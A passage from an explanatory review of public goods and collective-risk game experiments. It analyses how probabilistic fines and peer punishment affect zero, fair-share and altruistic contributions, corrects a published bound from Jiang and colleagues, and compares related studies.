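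The evidence fits a tendency better than a fixed type. People differ by degree in how much they are inclined to give, and the differences can last for many rounds, but expectations, the other players and the rules of the game can all outweigh them.

### Free riders who punish

A type based on contributions also leaves out how a person punishes others for their contributions. Albrecht and colleagues measured both contribution types and punishment in the same 628 people. After filling in the contribution table, participants played a linear game once, with a chance to punish afterwards. Each participant saw 11 sets of contributions by the three other players and decided how many punishment points to give each player. One set was real and the other ten were invented. Participants did not know which was real, and only their decisions for that set counted. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and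 took 3 tokens from the person punished.

Nearly half of the participants, 47 percent, punished people more heavily the less they had given. Another 40 percent never punished anyone. Fewer than 3 percent punished high contributors more heavily or punished regardless of contribution, and the rest had no clear pattern. The results for the two largest contribution types overlap less than one might expect:

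| Type in the contribution table | Punish low contributors | Never punish | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators (382 people) | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Free riders (130 people) | 32% | 56% | 12% |

About 41 people would give nothing no matter what the others gave, yet would pay to punish someone else for giving little. In a repeated game, self-interest could explain this, since a free rider gains if punishment frightens the others into contributing. But this game was played only once, so the punisher could not gain from it. Albrecht and colleagues found this combination hard to explain even with a standard theory in which people dislike unequal earnings. About a third of the conditional cooperators, by contrast, did not punish.

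The same participants then played ten rounds with punishment, most of them in fixed groups of four. The number of people in a group who punished low contributors predicted its contributions better than the number of conditional cooperators did. Over the last five rounds, groups with three or four punishers gave an average of 17.2 tokens out of 20, compared with 14.9 for groups with three or four conditional cooperators.

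Free riders also gave more when there were punishers in their group. A player who keeps one more token gains 0.6 tokens after subtracting what she loses from the fund. The average punisher responds with about 0.135 extra points, which cost the player 0.4 tokens, so one such punisher isn't enough to make contributing worthwhile for her. Two cost her about 0.8 tokens, so she does better by contributing. In that group her contributions could look like a conditional cooperator's, even though she would still write zero on every line of the table.

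## What each contribution earns, with and without a fine

In the experiment by Albrecht and colleagues, free riders gave more when their group had enough punishers to make keeping a token unprofitable. Comparing the earnings from keeping and giving is simpler with a central fine, because the fine depends only on whether a player gave 0 in that round.

Under the rules of Jiang and colleagues, a fine takes 3 units from a player who gave 0, plus her 1/*M* share of the 1-unit cost in a group of *M* players. At a punishment risk of *p*, giving 0 therefore costs her *p*(3 + 1/*M*) on average. Giving 1 costs 1 unit and giving 2 costs 2, whatever the punishment risk. In a group of five, the three choices cost:

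| Punishment risk (*p*) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.92 | 2.56 | 3.20 |
| Giving 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Giving 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Giving 0 is the cheapest choice up to a punishment risk of about 0.31, and the most expensive of the three above about 0.63. These costs leave out the group's target, which decides whether players keep what they have left, so a unit that gets the group to the target can be worth far more than it costs.

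### A group of zeros and a group of ones

If all *M* players give 1 unit in every round, the group collects exactly the target of 10*M* units, nobody pays a fine, and each player keeps 10 units for certain.

If all of them give 0 instead, each player starts with 20 units and expects to lose 10*p*(3 + 1/*M*) over the ten rounds. The group misses its target, so the players keep the remainder only with probability 1 − *L*, where *L* is the loss probability. Each player can expect

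(1 − *L*)(20 − 10*p*(3 + 1/*M*)).

In a group of five, this comes to the following amounts, to compare with the 10 units that each player in a group of ones keeps:

| Loss probability (*L*) | No fine | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 10.9 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

At a loss probability of 0.5, which Jiang and colleagues used in most of their sessions, the group of ones and the group of zeros earn the same on average without a fine, and any fine makes the group of ones better off. At a loss probability of 0.2, the group of zeros earns more until the punishment risk reaches about 0.23. At 0.8, it earns less even without a fine.

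A risk-neutral player cares only about these average earnings. A player who dislikes risk would prefer the group of ones at a loss probability of 0.5 even without a fine, because its 10 units are certain.

### The published bound and its correction

Jiang and colleagues made the same comparison and reached a different answer. According to their 2016 preprint, giving nothing is the more rational strategy as long as

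*p* ≤ *M*(1 − *L*)/(3*M* + 1).

The right-hand side is about 0.16 for a group of five and a loss probability of 0.5. The 2023 article by Jiang and colleagues gives the same formula.

They first left out the loss. A player in a group of zeros then has 20 − 10*p*(3 + 1/*M*) units and a player in a group of ones has 10, so zeros do at least as well when *p* ≤ *M*/(3*M* + 1). They then correctly noted that free riders collect their money only with probability 1 − *L*, but they multiplied the bound on *p* by this probability instead of multiplying the free riders' earnings by it.

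The published condition gives a wrong result for a game without fines. When *p* is 0, it holds for every loss probability, which implies that giving nothing is always at least as good as giving the fair share. But at a loss probability of 0.8, players average 4 units each if everyone gives nothing and keep 10 each if everyone gives the fair share.

To correct the bound, start from the condition that a group of zeros earns at least as much as a group of ones:

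(1 − *L*)(20 − 10*p*(3 + 1/*M*)) ≥ 10.

Dividing both sides by 10(1 − *L*) and rearranging gives

*p*(3 + 1/*M*) ≤ 2 − 1/(1 − *L*) = (1 − 2*L*)/(1 − *L*),

and therefore

*p* ≤ [*M*/(3*M* + 1)] × [(1 − 2*L*)/(1 − *L*)].

The published and corrected bounds nearly agree when loss is unlikely. For a group of five at a loss probability of 0.2, they are 0.25 and about 0.23. At a loss probability of 0.5 the corrected bound is zero, and above 0.5 it is negative, so in both cases a group of zeros is not the better one, however low the punishment risk.

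Jiang and colleagues describe the cost of punishment in two ways. In their methods section it is 1 unit per selfish player, but in the supplement to the preprint it is 1 unit per punishment event, however many players are fined. The term 1/*M* in their formula fits the cost per event. If the group instead pays 1 unit for each player fined, a group of five zeros pays 5 units and each member loses 4 units every time, not 3.2. The corrected bound at a loss probability of 0.2 would then fall from about 0.23 to 0.19. At 0.5 the bound does not change, because the two groups earn the same before any fine and any extra cost leaves the fined group with less.

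When punishment is certain (*p* = 1), a player in a group of five who gives 0 in every round would owe at least 32 units in fines but has only 20. Participants' pay ranged from 20 to 40 yuan, and the minimum was the show-up fee, so fines presumably could not push earnings from the game below zero. Even with that limit, a player who loses everything is worse off than one who keeps 10.

The error makes little difference to how Jiang and colleagues read their data. In the sessions with a loss probability of 0.5, their lowest punishment risk above zero was 0.2, which is higher than the published bound for every group size they used. In the sessions with a loss probability of 0.2, the same punishment risk is below both the published and the corrected bound if the group pays the cost once per event, so giving nothing is better by either bound. But they also wrote that above the bound the fair share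 is best because even a single defector would earn less. That is true if a player's partners all give 1 and don't make up for her zeros, but at a punishment risk of 0.2 and a loss probability of 0.5 it is false if they give nothing. With the cost charged per event, a player among four others who give 0 then averages 6.8 units by also giving 0 and 4.8 by giving 1 in every round.

### One player in one round

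A single player cannot choose for the others, so comparing whole groups does not settle what she should do. She has to decide whether to give 0 or 1 in the current round, taking everyone else's choices as given.

When the punishment risk is 0.4 in a group of five, a risk-neutral player does better by giving 1 than by giving 0, whatever the others do, provided she still has enough money to lose. Giving 1 reduces her savings by 1 unit, while giving 0 reduces them by 1.28 on average. If the group will reach or miss the target regardless of her choice, the smaller reduction is better, even though she may lose her remaining savings if the group misses. If her unit decides whether the group reaches the target, she has one more reason to give it.

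This holds whenever *p*(3 + 1/*M*) > 1, that is, when *p* is above *M*/(3*M* + 1). The threshold is about 0.29 for pairs, 0.31 for groups of five and 0.32 for groups of ten, and it does not depend on the loss probability. If the group pays the 1-unit cost only once per event, a player whose partners are already being fined adds nothing to that cost by giving 0 too. She then saves only 3*p* by giving 1, so the threshold that holds whatever the others do rises to one third.

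Below the threshold, giving 0 is cheaper, but a player may still want to give 1 because her unit might decide whether the group reaches the target. Consider a player in a group of five who has 11 units left before the last round, with a loss probability of 0.5. Without a fine, giving 1 costs her a unit if the group would have reached the target anyway. If her unit is decisive, she keeps 10 units instead of an even chance of keeping 11, an expected gain of 4.5. Giving 1 is therefore worthwhile if she thinks the chance of being decisive is at least 18 percent. With a punishment risk of 0.2, a needless contribution costs her 0.36 units more than giving 0 and a decisive one gains her 4.82, so a 7 percent chance is enough.

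A mild fine can change a player's choice even if it doesn't make giving 0 a mistake in every case. How much her choice changes depends on what she expects the others to do.

Contributions of 1 and 2 both avoid the fine, so the second unit is useful only if it helps the group reach its target. Even a high risk of punishment does not by itself make 2 better than 1.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models play the collective-risk game, proves that without fines, a player who gives less than another member of the same group always earns more than that member, unless loss is certain. Both face the same target and the same lottery, so they differ only in what they contribute.

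With a fine, a free rider and a partner also differ in the fines they pay, but they bear the same shared cost. A free rider, who gives 0 for ten rounds, pays 30*p* in fines on average, while a partner who gives 1 each round contributes 10 units. At a punishment risk of 0.2, the free rider is 4 units ahead of the partner before any loss. The two are level at a risk of one third, and at 0.5 the free rider is 5 units behind. A partner who gives 2 each round spends all 20 units and finishes 10 behind the one who gives 1.

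### Paying late

A player who can give 0, 1 or 2 units in each of ten rounds has 8,953 ways to give her fair share of exactly 10 units. Without a fine they all cost the same because, as Abou Chakra and Traulsen note, earnings do not depend on when a player contributes.

Timing can still affect what the other players do, and late contributors won out in the simulations by Abou Chakra and Traulsen. Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013) explain why in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*. A player who has given nothing by the halfway point can still contribute her own share by giving the maximum from then on, but she can no longer cover for anyone else, so the others have to give their shares or face the loss. A player who gives early can still be exploited, because she has the money and time left to make up for what others don't give.

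Real players delay less than simulated ones. Hilbe and colleagues suggest this is partly because participants play only once and have no chance to learn, and partly because the way the game is presented may lead them to think they should give a fair amount each round.

With a fine on zeros, giving 0 and then 2 costs *p*(3 + 1/*M*) more on average than giving 1 twice, although both contribute 2 units. In a group of five, the extra cost is 0.64 units at a punishment risk of 0.2 and 3.2 units when the fine is certain. A player who gives nothing for five rounds and 2 units in each of the other five pays it five times. At *p* = 0.2 she keeps 6.8 units if the group succeeds, while a player who gives 1 every time keeps 10, ignoring their shares of the cost of other people's fines. At a loss probability of 0.5, a member of a group that gives only zeros also averages 6.8, so she does no better than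 that.

Waiting also has value because a player who sees the others hold back can keep her own money. In a group of five, she could give 1 in the first round and 1 in the second, or 0 and then 2. Under either plan, she pays after the first round only if the group looks likely to succeed. Her estimate of the chance that the group will fail is *q*, the average cost of a zero is *c* = *p*(3 + 1/*M*), and we assume that her choice does not influence the others.

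If the group succeeds, waiting has cost her *c*. If it fails, waiting has saved her 1 − *c*, but she keeps that saving only with probability 1 − *L*. Waiting is the better plan when

*q* > *c* / [*c* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *c*)].

Without a fine, *c* is 0, so any doubt is a reason to wait. At a loss probability of 0.5 and a punishment risk of 0.05, she should wait if she thinks the chance of failure is above 28 percent. At a punishment risk of 0.2 the threshold is 78 percent, and above 0.31 she should never wait. An early contribution can also encourage conditional cooperators, which is another reason to pay. But contributing nothing can push the others to pay more, which is a reason to wait despite the fine.

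### Why zeros and twos can fall together

The three shares of choices are tied to the amount a group collects. Let *s*, *f* and *a* be the shares of selfish, fair-share and altruistic acts, which add up to 1. The average choice is then *f* + 2*a* units, and since *f* = 1 − *s* − *a*, this equals 1 + *a* − *s*. Over ten rounds,

mean total contribution = 10(1 + *a* − *s*).

So *a* equals *s* in a group that exactly meets the target. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, groups of five without a fine averaged only 4.79 units, so the share of selfish acts was 52 percentage points higher than the share of altruistic ones.

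Suppose a group exactly meets its target with 20 percent zeros, 60 percent ones and 20 percent twos, and a fine then turns every zero into a one. If the twos stayed at 20 percent, the average player would contribute 12 units, 2 more than needed. Players see after each round how much is still missing, so a self-interested player who had been giving 2 to fill a gap would have good reason to give 1. The twos could therefore disappear without anyone becoming less generous.

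This explanation does not work for a group far below its target. With 60 percent zeros, 32 percent ones and 8 percent twos, the average is 4.8 units. If the fine halves the zeros and the players who gave them now give 1, the average rises to 7.8, and every 2 would still help the group reach its target. The number of twos may fall in such a group because some players who used to give 0 in one round and make up for it with 2 in a later round now give 1 in both, which leaves the total unchanged.

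The identity limits how much of a change can be of this kind. The average total changes by 10 × (change in *a* − change in *s*), so if zeros fall by 30 percentage points and twos by 10, it rises by 2 units. At most 10 of the 30 points can then have been offset by the fall in twos, and the other 20 raised the total. The shares alone don't show whether the matched zeros and twos came from the same person, or from a free rider who began to contribute and a generous partner who no longer had to give extra.

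In either case, a fine for contributing nothing can reduce both selfish and altruistic contributions among players who care only about their own earnings. A fall in altruistic contributions is therefore weak evidence that punishment has discouraged altruists.

### Equal and unequal ways to reach the target

How easily a group settles on contributions of one depends on what other stable outcomes exist. In the game without fines, Hilbe and colleagues describe two kinds of Nash equilibrium. Either nobody gives anything, or the group meets its target exactly and no player gives more than the expected loss from failure, which is *L* times the starting sum. A player who had to give more would do better to stop contributing and risk the loss.

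Huynh and colleagues prove that these are the only equilibria when players do not randomise and the loss is not certain. If a group misses its target, anyone who paid would have kept more by paying nothing. If it overshoots, someone could have paid less and the group would still have reached the target. Huynh and colleagues also show that the ten-round game has the same equilibrium totals as a game in which each player names a total contribution.

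In the game of Jiang and colleagues, a player would give at most 20*L* units, where *L* is the probability of loss. When *L* is 0.8, this limit is 16 units, so five players who give 15, 15, 15, 5 and 0 are in equilibrium. The three who give 15 keep only 5 units, but each would average 4 by giving nothing. When *L* is 0.5, the limit is 10 units. Since the group needs an average of 10, everyone must give exactly that, and each player is only just willing to, because giving nothing would also leave 10 units on average.

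A small fine makes the fair share strictly better than giving nothing when the others pay theirs. It also brings back unequal splits, because giving nothing is now worth less than 10. Suppose that in a group of five, with a loss probability of 0.5 and a punishment risk of 0.2, one player gives 13 units, another gives 7, and the other three give 10 each. The player who gives 13 keeps 6.88 units after paying her share of the cost of fines. If she gave nothing, the group would fail and she would average 6.74. She is therefore better off accepting the unfair split, but would be better off refusing if she had to give 14.

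The fine rules out most contribution schedules if players follow fixed plans that do not depend on what others give. In equilibrium, no player gives 0 in one round and 2 in another, because giving 1 in both rounds would save money. A player whose total is 10 therefore gives 1 in every round, so only one of the 8,953 ways to contribute a fair share remains.

Everyone giving 0 also remains an equilibrium below a punishment risk of about 0.31, even though every member would earn more if everyone gave 1. No player in a group of five can reach the target alone, and giving 1 costs more than the fine it avoids, so the players face a coordination problem. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, find only two equilibria of the unfined game in which everyone gives the same amount, zero and the fair share, along with a continuum of unequal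 ones. Players cannot tell from the payoffs which equilibrium the others will choose.

In *The Role of Fairness Ideals in Coordination Failure and Success* (2025), participants said how people ought to play a coordination game before they played it. Groups of identical players agreed on one fair solution and were more likely to sustain efficient coordination than mixed groups, whose members had conflicting ideas of fairness. All players in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues began with the same 20 units and the same choices, so an equal split was the natural fair solution to expect.

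Above a punishment risk of about 0.31, the coordination problem largely disappears. Every player does better by giving at least 1 in each round, so the group is certain to reach its target and giving 2 is wasteful. The only equilibrium in fixed plans is for everyone to give 1 in every round. A player can tell from the rules alone that 1 is better than 0, but to conclude that 2 is wasteful she must also trust the others not to give 0.

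Even when every zero is certain to be fined, some players may have reason to give 2 if the group has fallen behind. Suppose five players have collected 44 units after nine rounds, and the loss probability is 0.5. If all of them give 1, the group ends on 49, one unit short of the target. If the other four give 1, a player with 11 units left keeps 9 for certain by giving 2, but has an even chance of keeping 10 or nothing by giving 1. Each player wants someone to give the extra unit, preferably someone else. If all five give 2, the group ends on 54 and wastes 4 units.

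## How the mix changes as a fine becomes more likely

In a group of five, a player who cares only about money should stop giving 0 once the risk of punishment passes about 0.31. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, students still gave 0 in roughly a fifth of their choices at a risk of 0.6, and zeros almost disappeared only at 0.8.

### The experiment at Wenzhou University

Jiang and colleagues ran their experiment at Wenzhou University in China between July and November 2013. The 720 participants were first- and second-year students from 15 subjects, including physics, law and advertising. Each of the 36 sessions had 20 participants, who sat in separate cubicles. Anyone who failed the quiz on the rules went home with the 20-yuan show-up fee. The others played in anonymous groups that stayed the same for all ten rounds.

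Players chose to contribute 0, 1 or 2 units on a screen that showed the punishment risk, their remaining money and the amount the group still needed. Those who chose 0 were then asked whether they expected a fine. Everyone then learned whether the computer had imposed one, how much the group had contributed that round, how many members had given 0 and how much money they themselves had left.

The extra question may have affected the results because it reminded players of the fine each time they gave 0. It was the same at every punishment risk, so it cannot explain why players behaved differently at 0.2 and 0.8. But groups without a fine presumably did not see it, so differences between groups with and without a fine may be partly due to the reminder.

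### How often players gave nothing

The table covers groups of five. Its counts of zero contributions and fines come from Jiang and colleagues, and the percentages are based on an assumed 400 choices at each punishment risk.

| Punishment risk | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions of 0 | 126 | 97 | 86 | 18 | 4 |
| Share of all choices | 31.5% | 24% | 21.5% | 4.5% | 1% |
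| Fines | 29 | 34 | 43 | 16 | 4 |

Jiang and colleagues do not give the number of choices behind each count, but it was probably 400. The 64 groups of five filled 16 sessions, an average of 20 players per session. Groups without a fine contributed an average of 4.79167 units per player, which equals 575 units divided by 120 players. Six is the smallest number of full sessions that can produce this average, so six sessions probably had no fine. If the other ten were split evenly among the five punishment risks, each risk had two sessions, with eight groups and 40 players making ten choices each.

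This also fits the summary in the 2023 article, where Jiang and colleagues write that the share of non-zero choices was stable at around 0.7 up to a punishment risk of 0.6 and then rose sharply. With 400 choices, the shares are about 69, 76 and 79 percent up to that risk, and 96 and 99 percent above it. "Stable" is a little too strong, since the share of zero choices fell by about a third between risks of 0.2 and 0.6.

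The share of zero contributions was already much lower at a punishment risk of 0.2. An average of 4.79 units is possible only if at least 52 percent of choices were zeros, compared with 31.5 percent at a risk of 0.2. The share fell this much even though the fine costs a zero contributor only 0.64 units on average, less than the unit she saves. It fell by another 10 percentage points from 0.2 to 0.6, and by 17 from 0.6 to 0.8.

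Fines were most frequent at a punishment risk of 0.6, where players still gave 0 fairly often and the computer punished half of those choices. If each fine took 3 units from the player and cost the group 1 more, these 43 fines used up 172 of the 800 units that the 40 players started with, while the four fines at a risk of 1, where punishment was certain, used up only 16.

### Fair-share and altruistic choices

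Jiang and colleagues' chart shows that as the risk of punishment increases, the shares of zeros and twos fall and the share of ones rises. The only share they give as a number is 87 percent ones, in groups of ten where the fine was certain.

For groups of five, we can infer more about the mix from the printed averages. When the fine was certain, players contributed an average of 10.15 units each, or 406 units across 40 players. With four zeros, that total requires ten twos and 386 ones, so about 97 percent of choices were ones, the fair share. Without a fine, the average was 4.79 units, which allows at most 48 percent ones. The share of fair-share choices therefore at least doubled.

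The fall in altruistic choices is harder to confirm from the average. Without a fine, altruistic choices could have made up anywhere from 0 to 24 percent of the total and produced the same average. When a fine was certain, they made up 2.5 percent, so the claim that they fell depends on the chart.

Jiang and colleagues explain the fall in more than one way. In the 2016 preprint, they suggest that players realised 1 unit was enough both to avoid the fine and to reach the target. In the abstract of the 2023 article, they write that high fines "demotivate some of the most generous altruists", but later in the article they suggest that altruists saw the target was within reach and chose to give less. Altruists would move from 2 units to 1 whether they had lost motivation or no longer needed to give extra, so we can't distinguish these explanations from the shares alone.

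Having fewer twos can make a group miss its target if it still has some zeros. At a punishment risk of 0.8, the eight groups had 18 zeros in total, a little more than two per group. A group with two zeros and no twos collects 48 units, short of its target of 50. Jiang and colleagues note that many groups missed the target even though most of their players gave the fair share.

At both punishment risks that Jiang and colleagues plotted, groups that reached the target collected about 1 unit per player in every round, which is consistent with steady, equal giving by their members.

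In groups that missed the target, players gave less after the fifth round when the punishment risk was 0.2. At the higher risk, they gave more per round and kept contributing to the end, although less and less as the last round approached. Jiang and colleagues think these players were trying to avoid further fines. That is plausible, because once a group can no longer reach its target, avoiding fines is the only financial reason left to contribute.

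### Why zeros fell so suddenly

If players compared only the average cost of the three choices, they would all stop giving 0 once the risk of punishment passed about 0.31. Their contributions did change suddenly, but mostly at higher risks. Players gave 0 a total of 183 times at risks of 0.4 and 0.6, although this cost them on average 0.28 units more than giving 1 at a risk of 0.4 and 0.92 units more at 0.6.

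Luck in avoiding fines does not explain this. The computer fined 35 percent of zero contributions when the announced risk was 0.4 and 50 percent when it was 0.6, so players escaped fines somewhat more often than they should have expected. But even at these rates, giving 0 cost an average of about 1.12 and 1.6 units in fines, respectively, which is more than the 1 unit it saved.

Players may differ in how likely a fine has to be before they stop giving 0. The share of zeros would then fall gradually if these thresholds were spread out and suddenly if many lay close together. The counts suggest that many lay between 0.6 and 0.8. Some players may give 0 because they enjoy the gamble. At a risk of 0.6, a player who gives 0 instead of 1 has a 40 percent chance of ending up 1 unit ahead and a 60 percent chance of ending up about 2.2 units behind. Others may not believe the announced risk applies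 to them, and players' own predictions of whether they would be fined suggest this.

The group target can make the mix change more sharply as a fine becomes more likely. When a fifth of choices are zeros, a group needs as many twos as zeros to reach the target, and a player may well conclude that it will fail. When only one choice in twenty is a zero, the target is close and a single unit is more likely to decide the outcome. A small increase in contributions can therefore encourage further contributions. But this feedback cannot explain the zeros at fine probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, because giving 1 was the cheaper choice even in a group that was bound to fail.

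The exact shape of the change is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues tested no punishment risk between 0.6 and 0.8, so a jump at 0.7 and a steep but smooth decline would look the same in their data. They probably tested only eight groups of five at each risk, and choices within a group are not independent. Two groups whose members stopped contributing could have produced most of the 86 zeros at 0.6. Without knowing how the zeros were spread, we cannot tell how much of the large gap between 86 and 18 came from a few groups.

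### Other loss probabilities

Jiang and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment at loss probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. They report that as the risk of punishment increased, contributions again rose and failures fell. But they give only average contributions and failure rates, so we do not know whether altruistic choices also became rarer in these sessions.

At a punishment risk of 0.2, 60% of groups missed the target when the loss probability was 0.2, 35% when it was 0.5, and 30% when it was 0.8. It makes sense that more groups failed at the lowest loss probability, where members of a group that gives nothing earn more than members of a group that gives the fair share.

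Jiang and colleagues find it puzzling that the failure rate stayed at 0.3 when the loss probability rose to 0.8, even though average contributions were noticeably higher. They suggest that free riders focus on their own earnings when the risk of loss is high. This is odd, because a greater risk of losing their savings gives selfish players more reason to help the group reach its target. The result may not need an explanation, since the three rates are consistent with 20 groups each, in which case 0.35 and 0.3 differ by one group.

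Jiang and colleagues do not state the group size for this comparison. If there were twenty groups, they were not groups of five, because there seem to have been only eight of those at each punishment risk. Jiang and colleagues also describe the target as "almost unreachable" for groups of five at a punishment risk of 0.2 and a loss probability of 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 0.35. The results for different loss probabilities may therefore come mainly from pairs.

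### Problems with the published numbers

Both papers report 232 groups in total, but they list 120 pairs, 64 groups of five and 16 groups of ten, which add up to 200. The list is probably right, because these 200 groups contain 720 people, which fills exactly 36 sessions of 20.

A more important problem is that it is unclear what the chart of the three behaviours counts. Jiang and colleagues write that groups of ten with a certain fine had the fewest free riders and altruists, with 87 percent contributing the fair share. But the four zeros and the average of 10.15 units in groups of five imply that about 97 percent of choices there were fair-share. The two statements cannot both be true if both count choices.

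One possible explanation is that the chart counts players, sorted by what each gave over the whole game. If there were 40 players in groups of ten at that risk, 35 of them would make up 87.5 percent. In groups of five, a few zeros and twos spread over several players could then leave a smaller share of exact fair sharers, even though almost all choices were ones. If so, the fall in "altruists" would mean that fewer players gave more than 10 units in total, and some of the others may still have given 2 in certain rounds.

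Jiang and colleagues also do not test whether the shares of the three behaviours change with the punishment risk. They report tests only for the comparison of loss probabilities, and they list degrees of freedom such as 0.59, although degrees of freedom in such tests are whole numbers. These values may be mislabelled p-values, in which case none of the differences tested was significant. The large fall in zero contributions is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for a fall in altruistic contributions is much weaker.

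### Central fines in linear games

A low risk of punishment can also raise contributions in a linear game. In *Weak and Strong Formal Institutions in Resolving Social Dilemmas*, Mekvabishvili (2023) had 183 participants in Georgia play a game with 20 units per round and a return of 0.375 from each unit in the fund. In two of the three treatments, the computer inspected each contribution with 90 percent probability. Players caught giving less than everything faced a fine of twice what they had kept, which the computer was supposed to impose on 90 percent of them in one treatment and 10 percent in the other.

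Keeping a unit gains a player 0.625 units before any fine. The average fine for each unit kept was 1.62 units in the strict treatment and 0.18 in the lenient one, so a player who cared only about money would have given everything in the first and nothing in the second. Average contributions were 92 percent of the available money in the strict treatment, 82 percent in the lenient one and 70 percent without any fine. As in Wenzhou, people gave more even when a fine was too unlikely to make giving profitable.

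Nobody in the lenient treatment ever had to pay a fine, which is suspicious. Players kept an average of 3.6 units per round, so at least 117 of their roughly 650 choices fell short of full contribution. Each of these had a 9 percent chance of a fine. If the computer drew each case separately, the probability that none led to a fine is about 2 in 100,000. Contributions began to decline after the fourth round, perhaps because players noticed that the frequent inspections never led to a fine.

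When Mekvabishvili removed the fines for a second set of ten rounds, average contributions dropped to 8.6 units after the strict treatment and 9.3 after the lenient one. Players who had never faced a fine averaged 14.1 units in their ten rounds. High contributions under a fine are therefore a poor guide to how much the same people would give without it.

Mekvabishvili mostly reports averages. He adds that players who held back under the strict fine kept only about 1.2 units on average, so most of the remaining selfishness consisted of giving slightly less than the full contribution.

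*Asymmetric Roles of Different Punishments under Centralized Sanctions* (Zhang, Nguepi Tsafack and colleagues, 2024) does report how contributions were distributed. In the experiment, 160 students played a linear game in groups of four for 30 rounds, again with 20 units per round. The computer fined players who gave less than their group's average, taking either one or three times the difference. Some treatments applied the fines in every round, and others only in randomly chosen rounds. The table gives the shares of choices. In the last three rows, these shares come from the average number of players making each choice per round.

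| Contribution | No fine | Small fine, every round | Small fine, random rounds | Large fine, every round | Large fine, random rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 4% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Less than 5 (including 0) | 29% | 7% | 8% | 2% | 3% |
| 5 to 15 | 56% | 23% | 45% | 14% | 47% |
| More than 15 | 15% | 70% | 47% | 85% | 50% |

Low contributions became rare under every kind of fine, and it made little difference whether the fine came in every round or at random. High contributions depended more on how certain the fine was. With a large fine in every round, 85 percent of choices were above 15 units, compared with 50 percent when the same fine came at random. Many more contributions were in the middle under the random fine.

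High contributions increased under all four fines, whereas Jiang and colleagues found that maximal contributions fell. In a linear game every extra unit contributed adds to the group's return, and only a player who gave all 20 units could be sure of avoiding a fine for giving less than the group's average. So making a fine more likely does not generally push people towards middling contributions.

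### Uncertain punishment by other players

In peer punishment, the uncertainty affects the punishers as well as the people they punish. In Sousa's (2010) *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, 96 participants in Nottingham played ten rounds of a linear public goods game in fixed groups of four and could assign each other up to ten punishment points. Each point cost the punisher 1 unit and the recipient 3. The points always took effect in one treatment. In the other two, they took effect with a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, and the experimenter drew a ball from a bingo cage to decide. Points that did not take effect cost the punisher nothing, and the recipient never learned of them.

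| Probability that punishment took effect | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.20 | 22.75 |
| 0.8 | 12.67 | 24.54 |
| 0.2 | 6.82 | 22.46 |

Contributions were about the same when the probability of punishment was 0.8 as when punishment was certain, but roughly half as high when it was 0.2. A player who gives nothing instead of 20 units saves 12. To make this unprofitable, the others must assign her a little more than four points in total if punishment is certain, and more than five if its probability is 0.8. At 0.2, no number of points is enough, because punishment could not reduce a player's earnings from the round below zero. If the other three give everything, a free rider earns 44 units and can lose at most a fifth of that on average, or 8.8 units, which is less than the 12 she saves.

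Sousa tested no probability between 0.2 and 0.8, so contributions could change suddenly or gradually within that range. He also had only eight groups per treatment. He reports the average, median and spread of contributions in each round, but not how many players gave nothing, a middle amount or everything over the game. We can therefore tell that weak enforcement lowers contributions, but not whether more players gave 0 or most gave a little less.

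Participants also assigned fewer punishment points when enforcement was uncertain, but they punished a player more if she had escaped earlier punishments. A 20 percent chance of enforcement therefore does not simply cut the expected punishment to a fifth, as it would with a central fine of fixed size.

The size of a penalty can also be uncertain. In *Risk and Retribution*, participants chose repeatedly between two systems of peer punishment. One multiplied every punishment by three, and the other multiplied it by a random number between 0 and 6. Most people chose the random system at first, but more moved to the predictable one as they learned that it paid better. The predictable system led to higher contributions and less punishment, mainly because fewer people punished high contributors.

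### Probability and size

Penalties too small to deter a player who cares only about money can still raise contributions. Engel (2014), in *Social preferences can make imperfect sanctions work*, found this in a linear public goods game. His explanation is that some people dislike earning more than others at the others' expense, so a small penalty can be enough to change their decision.

In *Deterrence by Imperfect Sanctions* (Engel, 2013), an earlier version of the work, a participant with no stake in the game imposed the penalties. Weak punishment helped to sustain contributions among people who had experienced free riding. Engel's findings concern the amount people gave, and a higher total does not show how many people stopped giving nothing.

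A dislike of exploiting others could also help explain why zero contributions were less common in Wenzhou at a punishment risk of 0.2 than without a fine. But players there may also have contributed because a single unit could decide whether the group reached its target and kept its savings. Engel's result comes from a linear game, which has no such target, so it is better evidence that weak penalties influence people through something other than their earnings.

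We cannot tell from the Wenzhou experiment whether players responded to the probability of the fine or to its average size, because raising the probability from 0.6 to 0.8 also raised the average fine from 1.8 to 2.4 units. Separating the two effects requires treatments that change the probability but keep the average fine the same.

Qin and Wang (2013), in *Using an exogenous mechanism to examine efficient probabilistic punishment*, compared fines of different sizes and probabilities in a game where the lowest contributor in each group risked a fine. A medium fine with a probability of 50 percent raised contributions more than a severe fine with a probability of 10 percent or a small but certain one. In *Deterrence or Punishment?* (2026), all three combinations increased cooperation, and the medium one again increased it most. Most of the effect came from the threat of a fine rather than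 from actual fines. Both studies measure overall cooperation, not the shares of low, middle and high contributions.

These results make it doubtful that certainty alone produced the change in Wenzhou, since a certain fine did worse than a 50 percent chance of a larger one. A direct test would compare a fine of 3 units at a punishment risk of 0.8 with a fine of 4 units at a risk of 0.6. Both would cost a player who contributes nothing 2.4 units on average, before the shared cost of punishment. If zero contributions were about equally rare in both cases, players would be responding to the average fine, but if they remained common at a risk of 0.6, the probability itself would matter.

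## How the result depends on which contributions are punished

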